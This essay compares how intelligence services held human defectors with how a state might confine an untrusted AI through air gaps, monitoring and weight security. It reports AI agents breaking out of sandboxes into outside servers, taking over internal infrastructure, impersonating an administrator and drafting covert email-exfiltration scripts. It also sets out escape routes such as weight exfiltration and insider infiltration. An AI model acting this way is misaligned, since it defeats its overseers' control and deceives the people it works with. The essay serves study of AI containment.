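# Holding a Human Defector and Holding an AI: Physical Confinement Compared with Containment on a Host's Machines

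## What a host takes on with a defector and with an AI

A defector is a person who leaves the service of one state and puts himself and his knowledge in the hands of a rival. His host is the state that takes him in, or the agency acting for it. The host hides him, questions him, finds him somewhere to live, and tries to keep his old service from reaching him and to stop him from going back. Intelligence services have long experience of this, but none has any publicly known experience of holding a harboured AI, meaning an AI system that a state runs on its own machines but did not build and has no good reason to trust. In both cases the host wants something from a source it cannot vouch for, so the older practice is an obvious place to look for guidance, although a person and a piece of software escape in very different ways.

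In November 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had defected to the United States three months earlier, walked out of a Washington restaurant and went to the Soviet embassy, as Fagone recounts in *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed his Mind* (2018). Once he was inside, the Americans no longer had him. In July 2026 software agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI systems outside human control, emphasizes that the models themselves were still running on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI therefore still had its models, even though the agents had broken into another company's servers.

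The weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, stayed at OpenAI. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model. The actions of OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code, use software and take many steps on its own. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* gives handling email and browsing the web as ordinary examples. OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a sandbox that gave an agent a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages, behind a network boundary that the company controlled separately and could set differently for each workload. An air gap is stricter,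 leaving a set of machines with no network connection to the outside. Host infrastructure is the computers, networks and supporting services on which a host runs an AI.

There is no public case of a state harbouring a rogue AI. The evidence on AI comes from laboratories that lost control of their own systems in 2026, and it probably makes a host's task look easier than it would be. OpenAI had trained the models in question and employed the people who knew them best. A state holding somebody else's model would start with less knowledge and expertise.

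### How an AI could come to a host

A defector comes because he decides to, even if danger at home leaves him little choice. Joseph Augustyn, who ran the CIA's resettlement centre from 1999 to 2001, told The Cipher Brief that the agency cannot force anyone to enter the United States or to accept its offer. An AI could arrive without making anything like a decision. A state's hackers might steal the weights from the developer. An employee might carry them out and perhaps defect too, in which case the host would have to assess both the employee and the AI, and the employee could explain the AI. Or the AI might copy itself onto the host's machines, with or without an invitation.

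There is a little evidence, all of it indirect, for the routes that involve people. thezvi, in *AI #190*, a weekly review of AI news from October 2026, reports that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, and asks how many more spies there are. The case suggests that a laboratory's staff can include someone working against it, though planting a bug is different from stealing a model. The essay in Hyperdimensional describes private conversations with people, some of them well funded, who said they mean to release swarms of AI agents on purpose. Someone willing to do that might also hand a model to a government, though this rests on one writer's account of those conversations.

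The agents in the July incident did not try to move themselves, either by copying their weights or by looking for other hardware to run on. Hyperdimensional nonetheless expects AI systems that do so sooner or later, and calls them "self-sovereign", a term borrowed from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Song and her co-authors describe a self-sovereign AI as having four abilities: it can set its own course, obtain and pay for its own computing, move its weights and the code that runs them between providers, and adapt its behaviour and tools to new surroundings. Paying for computing looks like the difficult part. A large language model needs a good deal of hardware, power and cooling whenever it runs, and the essay treats this expense as the technology's only intrinsic limit on endless self-copying.

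A state with a data centre could lift that limit immediately. The host's support for a harboured AI is therefore roughly equivalent to the house and stipend that, by Augustyn's account, the CIA gives a defector after his debriefing. The CIA's other commitments to a defector have no equivalent for an AI. The agency usually gives him a new identity and stays responsible for him until he dies. It cannot drop him for breaking the rules, as the US Marshals can drop a mobster from their witness protection programme. This later stage, in which the host sets the defector up in a life of his own and loosens its control over him, is called resettlement. A host that runs an AI can pause it, restart it from a saved copy, run ten copies at once or delete it, and no settled practice obliges the host to do otherwise.

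Copying also changes what the other side loses. The KGB lost Yurchenko when he defected, but a developer still has its model after someone steals a copy. Unlike a service that has lost a defector, the developer can question its own copy, work out roughly what the host is learning from the stolen one, and look for inputs that make both misbehave.

### Protecting and confining

Custody involves two jobs, protecting the subject from outsiders and keeping the subject from getting out. They are easy to mistake for a single job in a safe house, the guarded and undisclosed residence where a host keeps and questions a defector, because one guard at one door appears to do both.

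Yurchenko's case shows the difference between protecting a defector from outsiders and preventing him from leaving. Fagone writes that the round-the-clock guard made abduction impossible, so the KGB could recover its colonel only if he cooperated. When he did, the guard at his table stayed where he was. The United States did not regard Yurchenko as a prisoner, so this was not simply one young officer's lapse. In a broadcast that week, NPR's *VITALY YURCHENKO*, American officials said that he could leave the country once he had satisfied them that he really wanted to. The KGB could also learn what he was telling his hosts, because two Soviet moles, Aldrich Ames in the CIA and Robert Hanssen in the FBI, were sending it reports on the case.

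With an AI, a host relies on largely different equipment for confinement and for protection. OpenAI listed more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and tighter control over access to weights among its responses to the July incident. Sandboxes and network restrictions mainly confine the AI. Control over access to the weights mainly protects them from a thief or a crooked employee, although it would also hinder an AI trying to copy itself. Confinement failed in July. According to OpenAI, its network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and contact with prohibited destinations, but the agents got around them. The weights were never copied out, so a host that checked only whether the file was still in place and in nobody else's hands would have found nothing wrong.

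Even if a host builds a sandbox that no program can leave, an employee with access to the storage system can copy the model's weights. The employee can do this while the model is switched off and nothing is running in the sandbox.

An air gap comes closest to the guard at the door, because no traffic can pass in either direction without a connection. But it doesn't do either job completely. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, cautions that attackers with ingenuity or a bit of assistance can sometimes breach supposedly air-gapped systems. The host will also carry information across the gap every working day, because it keeps the AI for its answers.

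### Three ways past the host

A human defector has one body, so whether the host still holds him depends on where he is. Holding an AI depends on where its weights are, what the running model can act on, and where its outputs go. The host can lose control of any one of these while the other two appear secure.

The AI or a thief may copy the weights to machines that the host does not control, which is usually called exfiltration. The original goes on answering questions and nothing need be missing, so the host may learn of the copy only when it turns up somewhere else, if it ever does. Switching off the original has no effect on the copy. The host also cannot persuade the copy to return, as an intelligence service might persuade a defector who has had second thoughts. The remaining obstacle is that the new holder needs enough hardware to run the copy.

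The AI can also take over other machines while its weights stay where they are, as OpenAI's agents did. In that case, unlike exfiltration, the host can still shut the model down. Hyperdimensional observes that, if everything else had failed, somebody could have found the hardware that held the weights and unplugged it. But shutting down the model does not remove the accounts and programs it has already set up elsewhere, or make a stolen password secret again.

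Those other machines may include the host's own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to its agents; Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports the remark. The size of that chunk is open to argument, but OpenAI confirms that agents gained administrator-level control of an internal service that supplied software packages to its research systems. A host should take such a loss seriously whatever its size, because its infrastructure would include the tools it uses to monitor the AI. An AI that controlled those tools could make its other activity much harder to see.

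A smaller case shows how readily an attack on a machine shades into the deception of a person. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on their tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, relays the finding that they also posed as one of its administrators, through an account whose name differed from the real one by a single Cyrillic letter. (Moody dislikes the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism, and "defector" would be open to the same complaint if anyone applied it to the AI. On OpenAI's account the July agents were trying to solve the evaluations they had been given, and had not changed sides.)

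The AI's outputs can still affect people or systems outside, even when the model has no access to them. The closest real examples come from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, during those tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. Those models could reach real people and organisations directly, which a harboured AI behind an air gap could not do. The host's own analysts would still read its outputs, though, and could act on them.

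OpenAI disclosed an incident on 18 November 2026 in which, according to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The scripts would have done harm only if someone or something had executed them. A state that harbours an AI to get code, plans or technical advice from it would normally execute what the AI writes, and locks do not prevent the resulting harm. The host could block all the AI's outputs, but then it would have no use for the AI.

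A defector under guard can still affect the outside world through what he tells his hosts. Yurchenko's statements sent FBI agents after suspects in Texas and elsewhere while he was still under guard, and a lying defector could have sent them after innocent people. An AI might also copy itself elsewhere while the original keeps running on the host's machines, or operate equipment in another city from those machines. A human defector could not leave a duplicate in the safe house to fool the guards, or operate distant equipment without at least making a telephone call that they would notice.

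### Sourbut's four types

Oliver Sourbut's classification, published on 9 October 2026 and written mostly for general readers, lists four types of rogue AI activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut writes that the first two have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

His running example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and then into another company's servers. It is useful for a host to distinguish these two steps, because an AI that has a network connection for its ordinary work can break into other systems without first breaking out of anything. A host that monitors only the sandbox's boundary may miss such a break-in.

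Full escape seems to correspond most closely to exfiltration by the AI itself. The match is not exact, because a human thief can also take the weights. Sourbut has no reason to include theft, since it is not rogue AI activity, but a host has to account for it because the loss is the same whoever copies the weights.

Insider infiltration is closest to the problem of outputs, though the term is slightly odd for a harboured AI. It suggests an insider whom nobody meant to let in, whereas the host lets the AI in deliberately, knowing that it has no good grounds for trust. Once the host's staff rely on the AI's answers, the AI occupies something like the position of a trusted employee. Personnel security is the discipline that deals with risks from people inside an organisation. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) examines what personnel security could offer for AI insiders and finds no meaningful interplay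 between the two fields so far. It calls the risks from AI insiders even more opaque than those from human ones, which remain hard to understand and manage after many decades of effort.

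## How states have held human defectors

A host state usually gets a defector out of the country where he changed sides, hides him in a safe house, questions him, resettles him, and then watches over him, often until he dies. The United States has an unusually full public record of this work, partly because Congress investigated its failures and partly because unhappy defectors called journalists.

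### Arrival

A host may prefer that a defector delay his arrival. When Victor Gundarev, who ran counterintelligence for the KGB's station in Athens, offered himself to the CIA in January 1986, the local CIA chief asked him to stay in his job and spy from there. Gundarev refused (Wise, 1989, *It's Cold Coming Out*). The CIA then gave him a telephone number and a code name. On 14 February he told his embassy that he was going to the doctor, collected his seven-year-old son and the teacher with whom he was having an affair, and called the number from a pay phone. CIA officers met him in a suburb, moved him to another car and flew him out of Greece. That night four armed KGB men circled the American embassy for hours with their headlights off.

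At this stage the host controls the car, the aircraft, the entry papers and the decision to accept the defector, but not what he leaves behind. Gundarev's elder son, aged 14, was at school in Moscow. Yurchenko left a wife and a teenage son. He asked the Americans to keep his defection secret because he thought the KGB would leave his family alone as long as a Soviet court could not prove his treason.

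The CIA can bring defectors into the United States under Public Law 110, the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. The law lets the agency's director admit up to 100 foreigners a year for reasons of intelligence or national security, if the attorney general and the immigration authorities agree. The agency has probably never reached that limit, according to The Washington Times (2021). Augustyn, the former head of CIA resettlement, told The Cipher Brief that officers sometimes promise admission under this law to recruit a spy who is still in his post. The law covers only admission, so a host that wants to lock up a defector has to find its authority elsewhere, as the CIA did in 1964.

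That case concerned Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first approached the Americans in Geneva in 1962 and reached the United States on 12 February 1964. According to *The Monster Plot* (1976), the CIA's internal review of the case, Soviet representatives confronted him two days later, and he confirmed that he wanted to stay. A host cannot easily refuse the defector's home state such a meeting without looking like a kidnapper, and a clear answer from the defector helps the host.

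### The safe house

A safe house has to be obscure, but it also has to be near the officers who will do the questioning, because a long drive would waste their time and expose them more than necessary. In November 1985, a former official told Jeff Gerth of the New York Times that the CIA had several safe houses in northern Virginia, some rented and some owned, all within an hour's drive of headquarters. The agency kept Gerth's article in the same file as Sniffen's *CIA Portrays Yurchenko as Top-Level KGB Official* (1985).

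Yurchenko first stayed in a house in Oakton, Virginia. He later told reporters about another house, in a 500-acre subdivision with a lake, about 22 miles from Fredericksburg, and remarked that this was America's secret, not his. The host can choose an address that outsiders are unlikely to find, but after the defector leaves, the host relies on his goodwill to keep it secret.

The host decides who visits the house, whether the defector goes out, who goes with him and how much cash he carries. The guards also keep him company, which makes it harder for them to be strict. Nosenko's first guards called him the easiest and nicest defector they had worked with. Less than two weeks after he landed, he talked them into taking him to several Washington nightclubs. He also swung a fist at his case officer and tried to strangle one of his escorts. In March, after both incidents, the CIA took him to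 Hawaii for two weeks' rest, and he drank heavily throughout.

Nosenko's nights left him in poor condition to answer questions, though they did not mean that he was trying to get away. The CIA's reviewers doubted that he could respond sensibly the next day. It is much easier for a host to control where a defector spends the night than to make sure he sleeps.

### Questioning

American officers began questioning Yurchenko within hours of his landing, often asking him things they already knew to test his accuracy. Michael Rochford, a young FBI agent who spoke some Russian, transcribed the tapes at home each night, and other agents checked the claims against the bureau's files. By Fagone's account, Yurchenko gave important details about 55 to 60 KGB assets in America, some of them new to the FBI. He kept a yellow pad beside his bed and got up in the night to write down things for the morning.

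The host chooses who questions a defector, and it can unknowingly choose a spy for the country the defector left. The CIA sent Aldrich Ames to meet Yurchenko's plane, and when Rochford reached the safe house, Ames was already there talking with Yurchenko. In the first two or three hours, Yurchenko described two Americans who had sold secrets to Moscow, one from the CIA and one from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. He did not identify Ames, who was also working for the KGB. The guards had no reason to keep Ames out.

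Defectors also understand that they become less useful to the host as they answer its questions. Nosenko worried, when his case officer showed him a schedule for systematic debriefing, that the CIA would get all his information and then have no need of him. Gundarev complained years later that the promises had come when he was a "fresh lemon". A defector therefore has some reason to give out his information slowly, and the host has some reason to keep making promises. The host can set the timetable for questioning but cannot ensure good answers. After an early session with the FBI, Nosenko said that its agents were treating him like a criminal and that he would not speak to them again. He did speak to them again, but reluctantly.

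### Yurchenko's three months

Yurchenko had walked into the American consulate in Rome on 1 August 1985. He asked for money and anonymity, and the Americans promised him both, along with free health care for life. He believed he was dying of stomach cancer, as his mother had. Colin Thompson, who became his main CIA handler, thought Yurchenko wanted to spend the rest of his life somewhere remote in America with a Russian-speaking woman to look after him.

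The woman he had in mind was Valentina Yereskovsky, a former mistress married to a Soviet diplomat in Montreal. In late September the CIA took him to her door, ready to offer her asylum. She called him a traitor and shut the door. In Montreal he also found a newspaper story about an important Soviet defector that gave details of his case but not his exact name. American agents suspected that the CIA's director, William Casey, had leaked the details. Yurchenko told Thompson that the Americans had betrayed him and his family.

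His handlers tried to cheer him up with a two-week road trip through the Southwest, where he saw the Grand Canyon and learned some golf. Near the end of it he picked out a photograph of Ronald Pelton, the former National Security Agency analyst he had described in August. Because he had identified Pelton, the Americans told him he might have to testify in court, which would expose him publicly. Back in Virginia, CIA doctors found that he had a minor bowel disorder and no cancer. The news seemed to crush him. Rochford thinks this was because Yurchenko had been setting things right, believing he would soon die, and now learned that he would live.

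On 2 November Yurchenko persuaded a young, inexperienced guard to take him shopping in Manassas. He was carrying a few thousand dollars the CIA had given him to spend. He bought a hat and a razor to shave off his moustache, rang a contact at the Soviet embassy from a pay phone, and suggested a French restaurant in Georgetown. Over the meal he asked the guard whether America shot defectors who tried to escape. The guard said it did not. Yurchenko said goodbye, added that it would not be the guard's fault if he did not return, and walked for 20 minutes to the embassy.

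The CIA could have refused him the cash, the telephone call or the outing, or sent more than one guard. Once he stood up to leave, the agency had few options, because he was not a prisoner.

Two days later Yurchenko appeared at a press conference in the embassy. He said someone had splashed him with liquid in St Peter's Square, that he had woken up in Virginia, and that the CIA had drugged him, questioned him and made him play golf. A CIA spokeswoman later called his charges "absolutely ridiculous". According to Sniffen, the agency also published a three-page biography of him to rebut suggestions that he had been a minor figure. Yurchenko flew to Moscow on 6 November. Some American officials suspected that the KGB had sent him, but former KGB officers later told their old opponents that he had been a real defector.

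He had told his American questioners why the KGB would want him back. Re-defection, a defector's return to the state he left, casts doubt on every later defector. So the Soviets gained from his return even though he had already given away most of what he knew.

### The confinement of Nosenko

Wise attributes the loose guard on Yurchenko to the CIA's earlier treatment of Nosenko. After that case, he writes, the agency took great care to avoid violating defectors' civil rights. He cites no document that proves the connection, but Nosenko's treatment was bad enough to explain some caution.

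Before Nosenko reached America, the senior officers responsible for him had decided that the KGB had sent him. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had strongly influenced their view. On 9 February 1964 the head of the CIA's Soviet division assured Nosenko that the agency believed him. The next day he told headquarters that Nosenko was a KGB agent on a mission. He expected Nosenko to run if he learned of these doubts, so he planned to lock Nosenko up before revealing them.

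The CIA took the matter to the Justice Department on 2 April. Nosenko had entered on "parole" to the agency, an arrangement for letting a foreigner into the country without formally admitting him. The department thought the CIA could interpret this as parole to a particular place, which would give it some justification for detaining him for questioning. But if he asked to go back to the Soviet Union, the agency technically could no longer hold him.

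Nosenko could not use that exit. After the first hostile interrogation, he said he might consider a third country because he could not return to the USSR. CIA officers prepared to warn him, if he raised the idea again, that they would tell any such country about his supposed mission and personal behaviour.

The confinement began on 4 April with a polygraph test. The examiner had instructions to tell Nosenko that he had failed, whatever the result. Guards then held him in a house in Clinton, Maryland. The original plan copied the regime of the Lubyanka, the KGB's Moscow prison, as an American professor had described it after his detention in 1963. The plan called for the smallest room in the house, a cot, a hard chair, a slop pail and a bulb that burned day and night. The guards were not to talk to him or smile in his presence. The CIA's Office of Security objected to parts of the plan and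 wanted a heated room, no slop pail and no aggressive arrest at night.

Under a policy drawn up that August, if he refused to answer, he would lose his cigarettes, then his table, chair, reading matter, ruler, and finally his paper and pencil.

In August 1965 the CIA moved Nosenko to a detention site it had built for him. The officers handling him had concluded that the house in Clinton looked temporary, which let him keep hoping. They designed the new building to make him feel that only a confession would get him out. Wise describes a windowless concrete cell eight feet square. The guards wore earphones when they watched television so that he could not overhear it. The CIA allowed him one book a week until November, when it stopped giving him any.

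The CIA was holding the defector for questioning, but by January 1966 it had stopped questioning him, and nobody from its Soviet division had seen him for five months.

Nosenko showed signs of mental decline in confinement, though his keepers sometimes thought he was faking them. In July 1964 a CIA doctor recorded Nosenko's belief that guards were photographing him through pinholes. The doctor judged the belief sincere and called it a first sign of disintegrating personality, but recommended only some furniture and reading and writing materials. Early in 1966 Nosenko reported voices coming from his shoe, his spoon, an aircraft and a bird, and the same doctor decided that he was faking. When a security officer asked whether long confinement could drive a prisoner mad, the doctor said that it could, and often did under milder conditions, but the meeting led to no change in how Nosenko was held.

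The CIA held Nosenko in solitary confinement for three and a half years, but he did not confess that the KGB had sent him. In April 1966 he wrote two abject letters about his past conduct, much in the style of a Soviet prisoner's self-criticism. He admitted in them that he had never risen above captain, although his documents gave his rank as lieutenant colonel. Later that year a senior polygraph specialist reviewed his 1964 test and found that the examiner had grossly misinterpreted it, sometimes recording lies where Nosenko was known to be truthful.

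The CIA's reviewers concluded in 1976 that the doubts about Nosenko were "of our own making". They thought the agency could have accepted him as readily as it had many other Soviet officers if it had handled him properly. They called his long incarceration morally indefensible and proposed a written code of conduct for employees. The reviewers were career officers from the branch that had held him, so their verdict did not come from hostility to the CIA. They barely covered the FBI's part in the case.

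They also considered the intelligence lost. Nosenko had suggested two Soviet diplomats, both old friends, as possible recruits. The Soviet division suspected that they were bait and tried only periodically to follow up. By 1976 Nosenko was working for the CIA and the FBI. The senior reviewer thought that keeping him productively busy also reduced the risk that he would sue.

### The KGB as host

Yurchenko's earlier career gives some idea of how the KGB looked after defectors to the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's biography of him, from 1980 to 1985 he had headed a department that investigated leaks and suspected treason among KGB staff. The department also worked with defectors, including the former British spies Kim Philby and George Blake. Even celebrated defectors apparently remained its responsibility, whereas defectors in Washington moved to a resettlement office once counterintelligence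 officers had finished with them.

In November 1985, the KGB posted guards at the Soviet embassy in Washington to keep Yurchenko from sneaking out before his flight to Moscow. Victor Cherkashin, its counterintelligence chief there, welcomed him warmly but knew from American sources that the kidnapping story was false. He feared that Yurchenko might want to go back to his American friends after a day or two. An American guard had let Yurchenko leave his table, and nobody at the embassy seems to have intended to give him the same freedom.

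At a second press conference, in Moscow, a Soviet doctor said that American drugs had damaged Yurchenko's brain. A US administration official told Bill Gertz of The Washington Times that this claim was meant to prepare for shutting Yurchenko in a psychiatric hospital. The prediction seems to have been wrong. The KGB gave Yurchenko a medal, because punishing him would have shown the Americans that it knew he was a real defector and made them wonder how it knew. In the early 2000s, former KGB officers told a retired CIA man that Yurchenko was working in security at a Moscow bank.

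### Resettlement and the 1987 hearings

The loss of Yurchenko drew Congress's attention to what the United States did with defectors after questioning them. In August 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, told the CIA's director that he had commissioned a staff investigation (*Letter to William H. Webster from Sam Nunn*, 1987). The subcommittee held hearings on 8, 9 and 21 October. The official record is *Federal government's handling of Soviet and Communist bloc defectors* (1987).

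The staff found that the CIA, the immigration service and the State Department often failed to interview defectors adequately or to help them adjust financially and psychologically. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors*, they thought these failings were especially serious for lower-level defectors such as scientists. Webster agreed that there was "a vacuum" in the handling of most defectors, but said the CIA was responsible only for high-ranking ones with national security value. He told the senators that he had more officers working with defectors, and more experienced ones. He also doubted that good handling could keep every defector, saying that those who wanted to leave were often just homesick.

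The CIA told Wise that by 1989 it had also increased the programme's budget and staff, brought in more senior managers and more people with the right languages, strengthened its psychological counselling, and set up an outside board to hear defectors' grievances. Former CIA officials said that until recently the work had gone to officers waiting for retirement. People who followed the programme closely thought it had improved. But Augustyn found the resettlement centre somewhat in disarray when he took it over in 1999, so the improvements may not have lasted or may never have been complete.

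Money was the host's most obvious source of leverage at this stage, and the host distributed it very unevenly. William Geimer, who ran a private foundation that helped defectors, described three tiers to Wise. People admitted under Public Law 110, mostly intelligence officers and spies, received good pay and a commitment to lifelong support if they needed it. Mid-level officials, whom CIA staff called "55s" (roughly half of 110), received partial support. Students, athletes, artists and minor officials got only a handshake. Geimer said the agency did not tell the top tier about the lifelong commitment, and indicated that their uncertainty helped it control them.

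The CIA also had power over defectors because they depended on it for identity documents. Gundarev lived under a new name with his son and the teacher, whom he had since married, on more than $30,000 a year from the CIA. The agency complained that he had not looked for work. He replied that he could not, because he was not allowed to use his real name and the CIA had not given him documents to show employers a past under his new one. He also said that the agency had broken a promise of quick citizenship, which officials familiar with the case denied. CIA officials blamed other agencies for delays over documents, but some defectors suspected that the CIA was using the delays to control them.

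The CIA controlled defectors' money and papers, but it resettled some of them badly. Anatoly Bogaty, who had been the acting KGB chief in Morocco, received almost a million dollars and lost it after entrusting it to an adviser the agency had recommended. Eugeny Novikov, an Arab specialist from the Communist Party's Central Committee, ended up as a bellhop at a Virginia motel. The CIA urged Alexandra Costa, a former professor with degrees in sociology and Scandinavian languages, to go to secretarial school. These cases show that the host could withhold a job more easily than it could find a suitable one. But they are weak evidence of how often resettlement failed, because they went badly enough to reach a journalist, while contented defectors had good reason to stay quiet.

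Contact with home was the hardest thing for families to give up. Augustyn's staff told defectors' children not to contact anybody from their old lives, and sometimes told a husband or wife not to contact a mother or brother. Many spouses learned of the spying only when the CIA was packing up the household. The agency could explain to a teenager that a message home might get people killed, but after resettlement it relied largely on the family's caution.

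### Watching for life

Augustyn estimates that the CIA has several hundred of these cases open. The agency urges defectors to change their names but cannot make them do so, and some refuse out of respect for their family or ancestors. All the valuable Chinese defectors the resettlement centre handled took new identities. Augustyn thought they were more cautious than the Russians because they feared that Beijing could find them through Chinese communities and universities abroad.

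The CIA was able to choose how Oleg Smolenkov, a Kremlin aide, left Russia with his family in 2017. He settled in Stafford, Virginia, and kept his name. In 2019 CNN reported that the United States had extracted an important Russian source. The report did not identify Smolenkov, but Moscow promptly named him in response, and he had to flee his home.

Aleksandr Poteyev ran Moscow's programme of deep-cover agents abroad. He began working for the CIA around 1999, and in 2010 he helped the FBI uncover ten of those agents in America. The Washington Times reports that he later used his real name to buy a fishing licence, and that Russian agents in Florida nearly tracked him down as a result. A host could probably not prevent this sort of mistake without following a resettled man into every shop and office he visits.

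Sometimes the old state can persuade a defector to return, so it does not need to find him. Alexander Zaporozhsky, a KGB colonel whom the CIA had brought to America, accepted an invitation to a reunion in Moscow in 2001. Senior CIA officials told him that it was not safe, but they had no power to stop him and by then could do little more than warn him. Russian officers arrested him at the airport, and a court sentenced him to 18 years. Russia released him, emaciated, in the prisoner exchange of 2010, and he returned to the United States.

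### Why most defectors stayed

The CIA keeps the number of its defectors secret, so outsiders cannot work out what share went back. Clair George, a former head of CIA operations, said privately in the 1980s that the programme included about 750 people, some of whom had defected as early as the Second World War. Yurchenko and Zaporozhsky stand out partly because so few others went back. Most resettled defectors had no guard at the door, so guarding cannot explain why the rest stayed.

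Gundarev's case gives a better idea of the reasons. He depended on his host and feared the state he had left. After three years in America he was angry enough to tell a journalist that he was thinking of going back. But he had a mortgage, a young son and an income from the CIA, and he could not easily earn another without the agency's help with documents. When he telephoned the Soviet embassy, he asked to meet its officials in the safety of the State Department, because he assumed that a Soviet court had convicted him and wanted to find out his sentence.

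Fear was probably the strongest of these restraints, and the host did not have to create it. It also made Nosenko's imprisonment possible, since his only legal way out was to return to Moscow. But it weakened when a defector could believe, rightly or wrongly, that his old service would treat him kindly. Yurchenko returned with a story of being kidnapped, which the KGB found convenient to accept, and Zaporozhsky thought post-Soviet Russia had become more lenient.

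Having only one body also kept defectors in place. Yurchenko could not try living in Moscow for a month without giving up his place in Virginia, and the Americans soon knew he had gone. His guard telephoned Thompson the same afternoon, and CIA and FBI men searched Georgetown until about three in the morning.

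## How an AI is held: air gaps, monitoring and weight security

Most resettled defectors stayed where they were, usually without a guard, because they feared their old service and depended on their new host. A host cannot count on fear or dependence to keep an AI in place, so it has to rely on equipment and the people who run it. It can cut the AI's machines off from outside networks, record and review what the AI does, and make the weights hard to copy. AI laboratories and security specialists developed these measures for models the laboratories had trained themselves, so a host would have to adapt them to a model that came from someone else.

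### What an air gap cuts

A firewall blocks some of the traffic on a connection, so it works only while it is configured correctly and its software has no exploitable flaw. An air gap removes the connection, so there is none to misconfigure, and it works against remote hackers as well as the AI.

The isolated area can be much larger than one room. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an isolated network that may span several data centres and offices. Encrypted links connect the sites to one another, but no site is connected to an outside network. Anyone who uses the network has to work in a hardened room with an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding keeps the equipment's stray radio signals inside, mainly to defeat eavesdroppers but also to guard against misbehaving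 models.

The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open-source models on its own air-gapped servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information. This is good evidence that a model can do useful work without an outside connection, but poor evidence that an air gap can hold a model that is trying to get out, because the company apparently wanted to keep its data away from AI developers.

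Most AI companies could not do the same with their products. The American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A host with a few dozen analysts and no customers would not face that limit.

### What still has to cross

An isolated AI's host has to bring in the material the AI works on. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans it for content designed to corrupt or hijack an AI model. People review what the software flags, and anything that fails the screening stays in quarantine. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they list this among the draft's main open questions.

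When operators screen data entering an air-gapped system, they are protecting a trusted model from suspect data. A host would have the opposite problem, because the AI itself would be the most suspect thing it brought across the gap. Nobody could screen the weights the way a reviewer screens a document, because the weights are a very long list of numbers with no readable instructions.

Software has to cross as well, including updates and repairs. In the draft, no program may run next to the weights until staff have tested it and signed it cryptographically. The signature shows who approved the program and that nobody has altered it since. Staff may not write and try out code there interactively. This rule slows ordinary engineering a good deal, but it would also keep an AI from simply writing a program and running it on the machines that hold its weights.

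Small results can then pass through a controlled connection to the rest of the isolated network, but somebody has to carry large ones out on encrypted drives.

People cross the air gap every day. The draft requires them to enter through a pair of interlocking doors that let one person through at a time. Only staff with the highest internal clearance may go in without an escort, two of them must be present at all times, and a visiting repairer needs continuous supervision. These rules govern the objects people carry, but RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, in his head. An analyst can leave with an AI's advice in the same way, and the host normally wants him to.

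### What the cut costs

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September 2026 that disconnecting models is also difficult because training uses many kinds of tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. The engineer complained that almost every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered secure sandboxing a solvable problem.

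The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose would partly meet Adler's objection. Researchers could stay in San Francisco and work from a hardened office with an encrypted line to the data centre. But each office would be expensive to build, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against the most capable states.

A state would probably pay less than a company for the same isolation, because intelligence agencies already have hardened rooms and staff who are used to leaving their phones outside. A host would also be running a finished model, so it would need far fewer environments than a laboratory training a new one. The host's costs would rise if it retrained the AI or studied it closely, because specialists would need to change the software often. Repairs would be slow in any case, because at RAND's highest security level staff may not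 connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

### OpenAI's offline training

Since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI has partly adopted this kind of isolation. A company statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" built for models in training. The models can learn to browse, search and use applications in this stored copy of web content without touching a live website.

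On 20 September a model got out through a configuration mistake and gained limited internet access. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to 2 September, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI paused frontier training (the training of its most advanced models) for the rest of the month. On 1 October it resumed using these models internally and training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt steers what it learns. On 23 October the company announced that frontier training would run without live internet access.

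OpenAI's own wording suggests that the stored web was already in use at the time of the September incident and that the model got out of it, though some press accounts present it as the company's response to the incident. If it was already in use, the training systems still had some physical path to the internet, and a faulty setting opened it. A true air gap would remove that path, but OpenAI has not claimed to have one.

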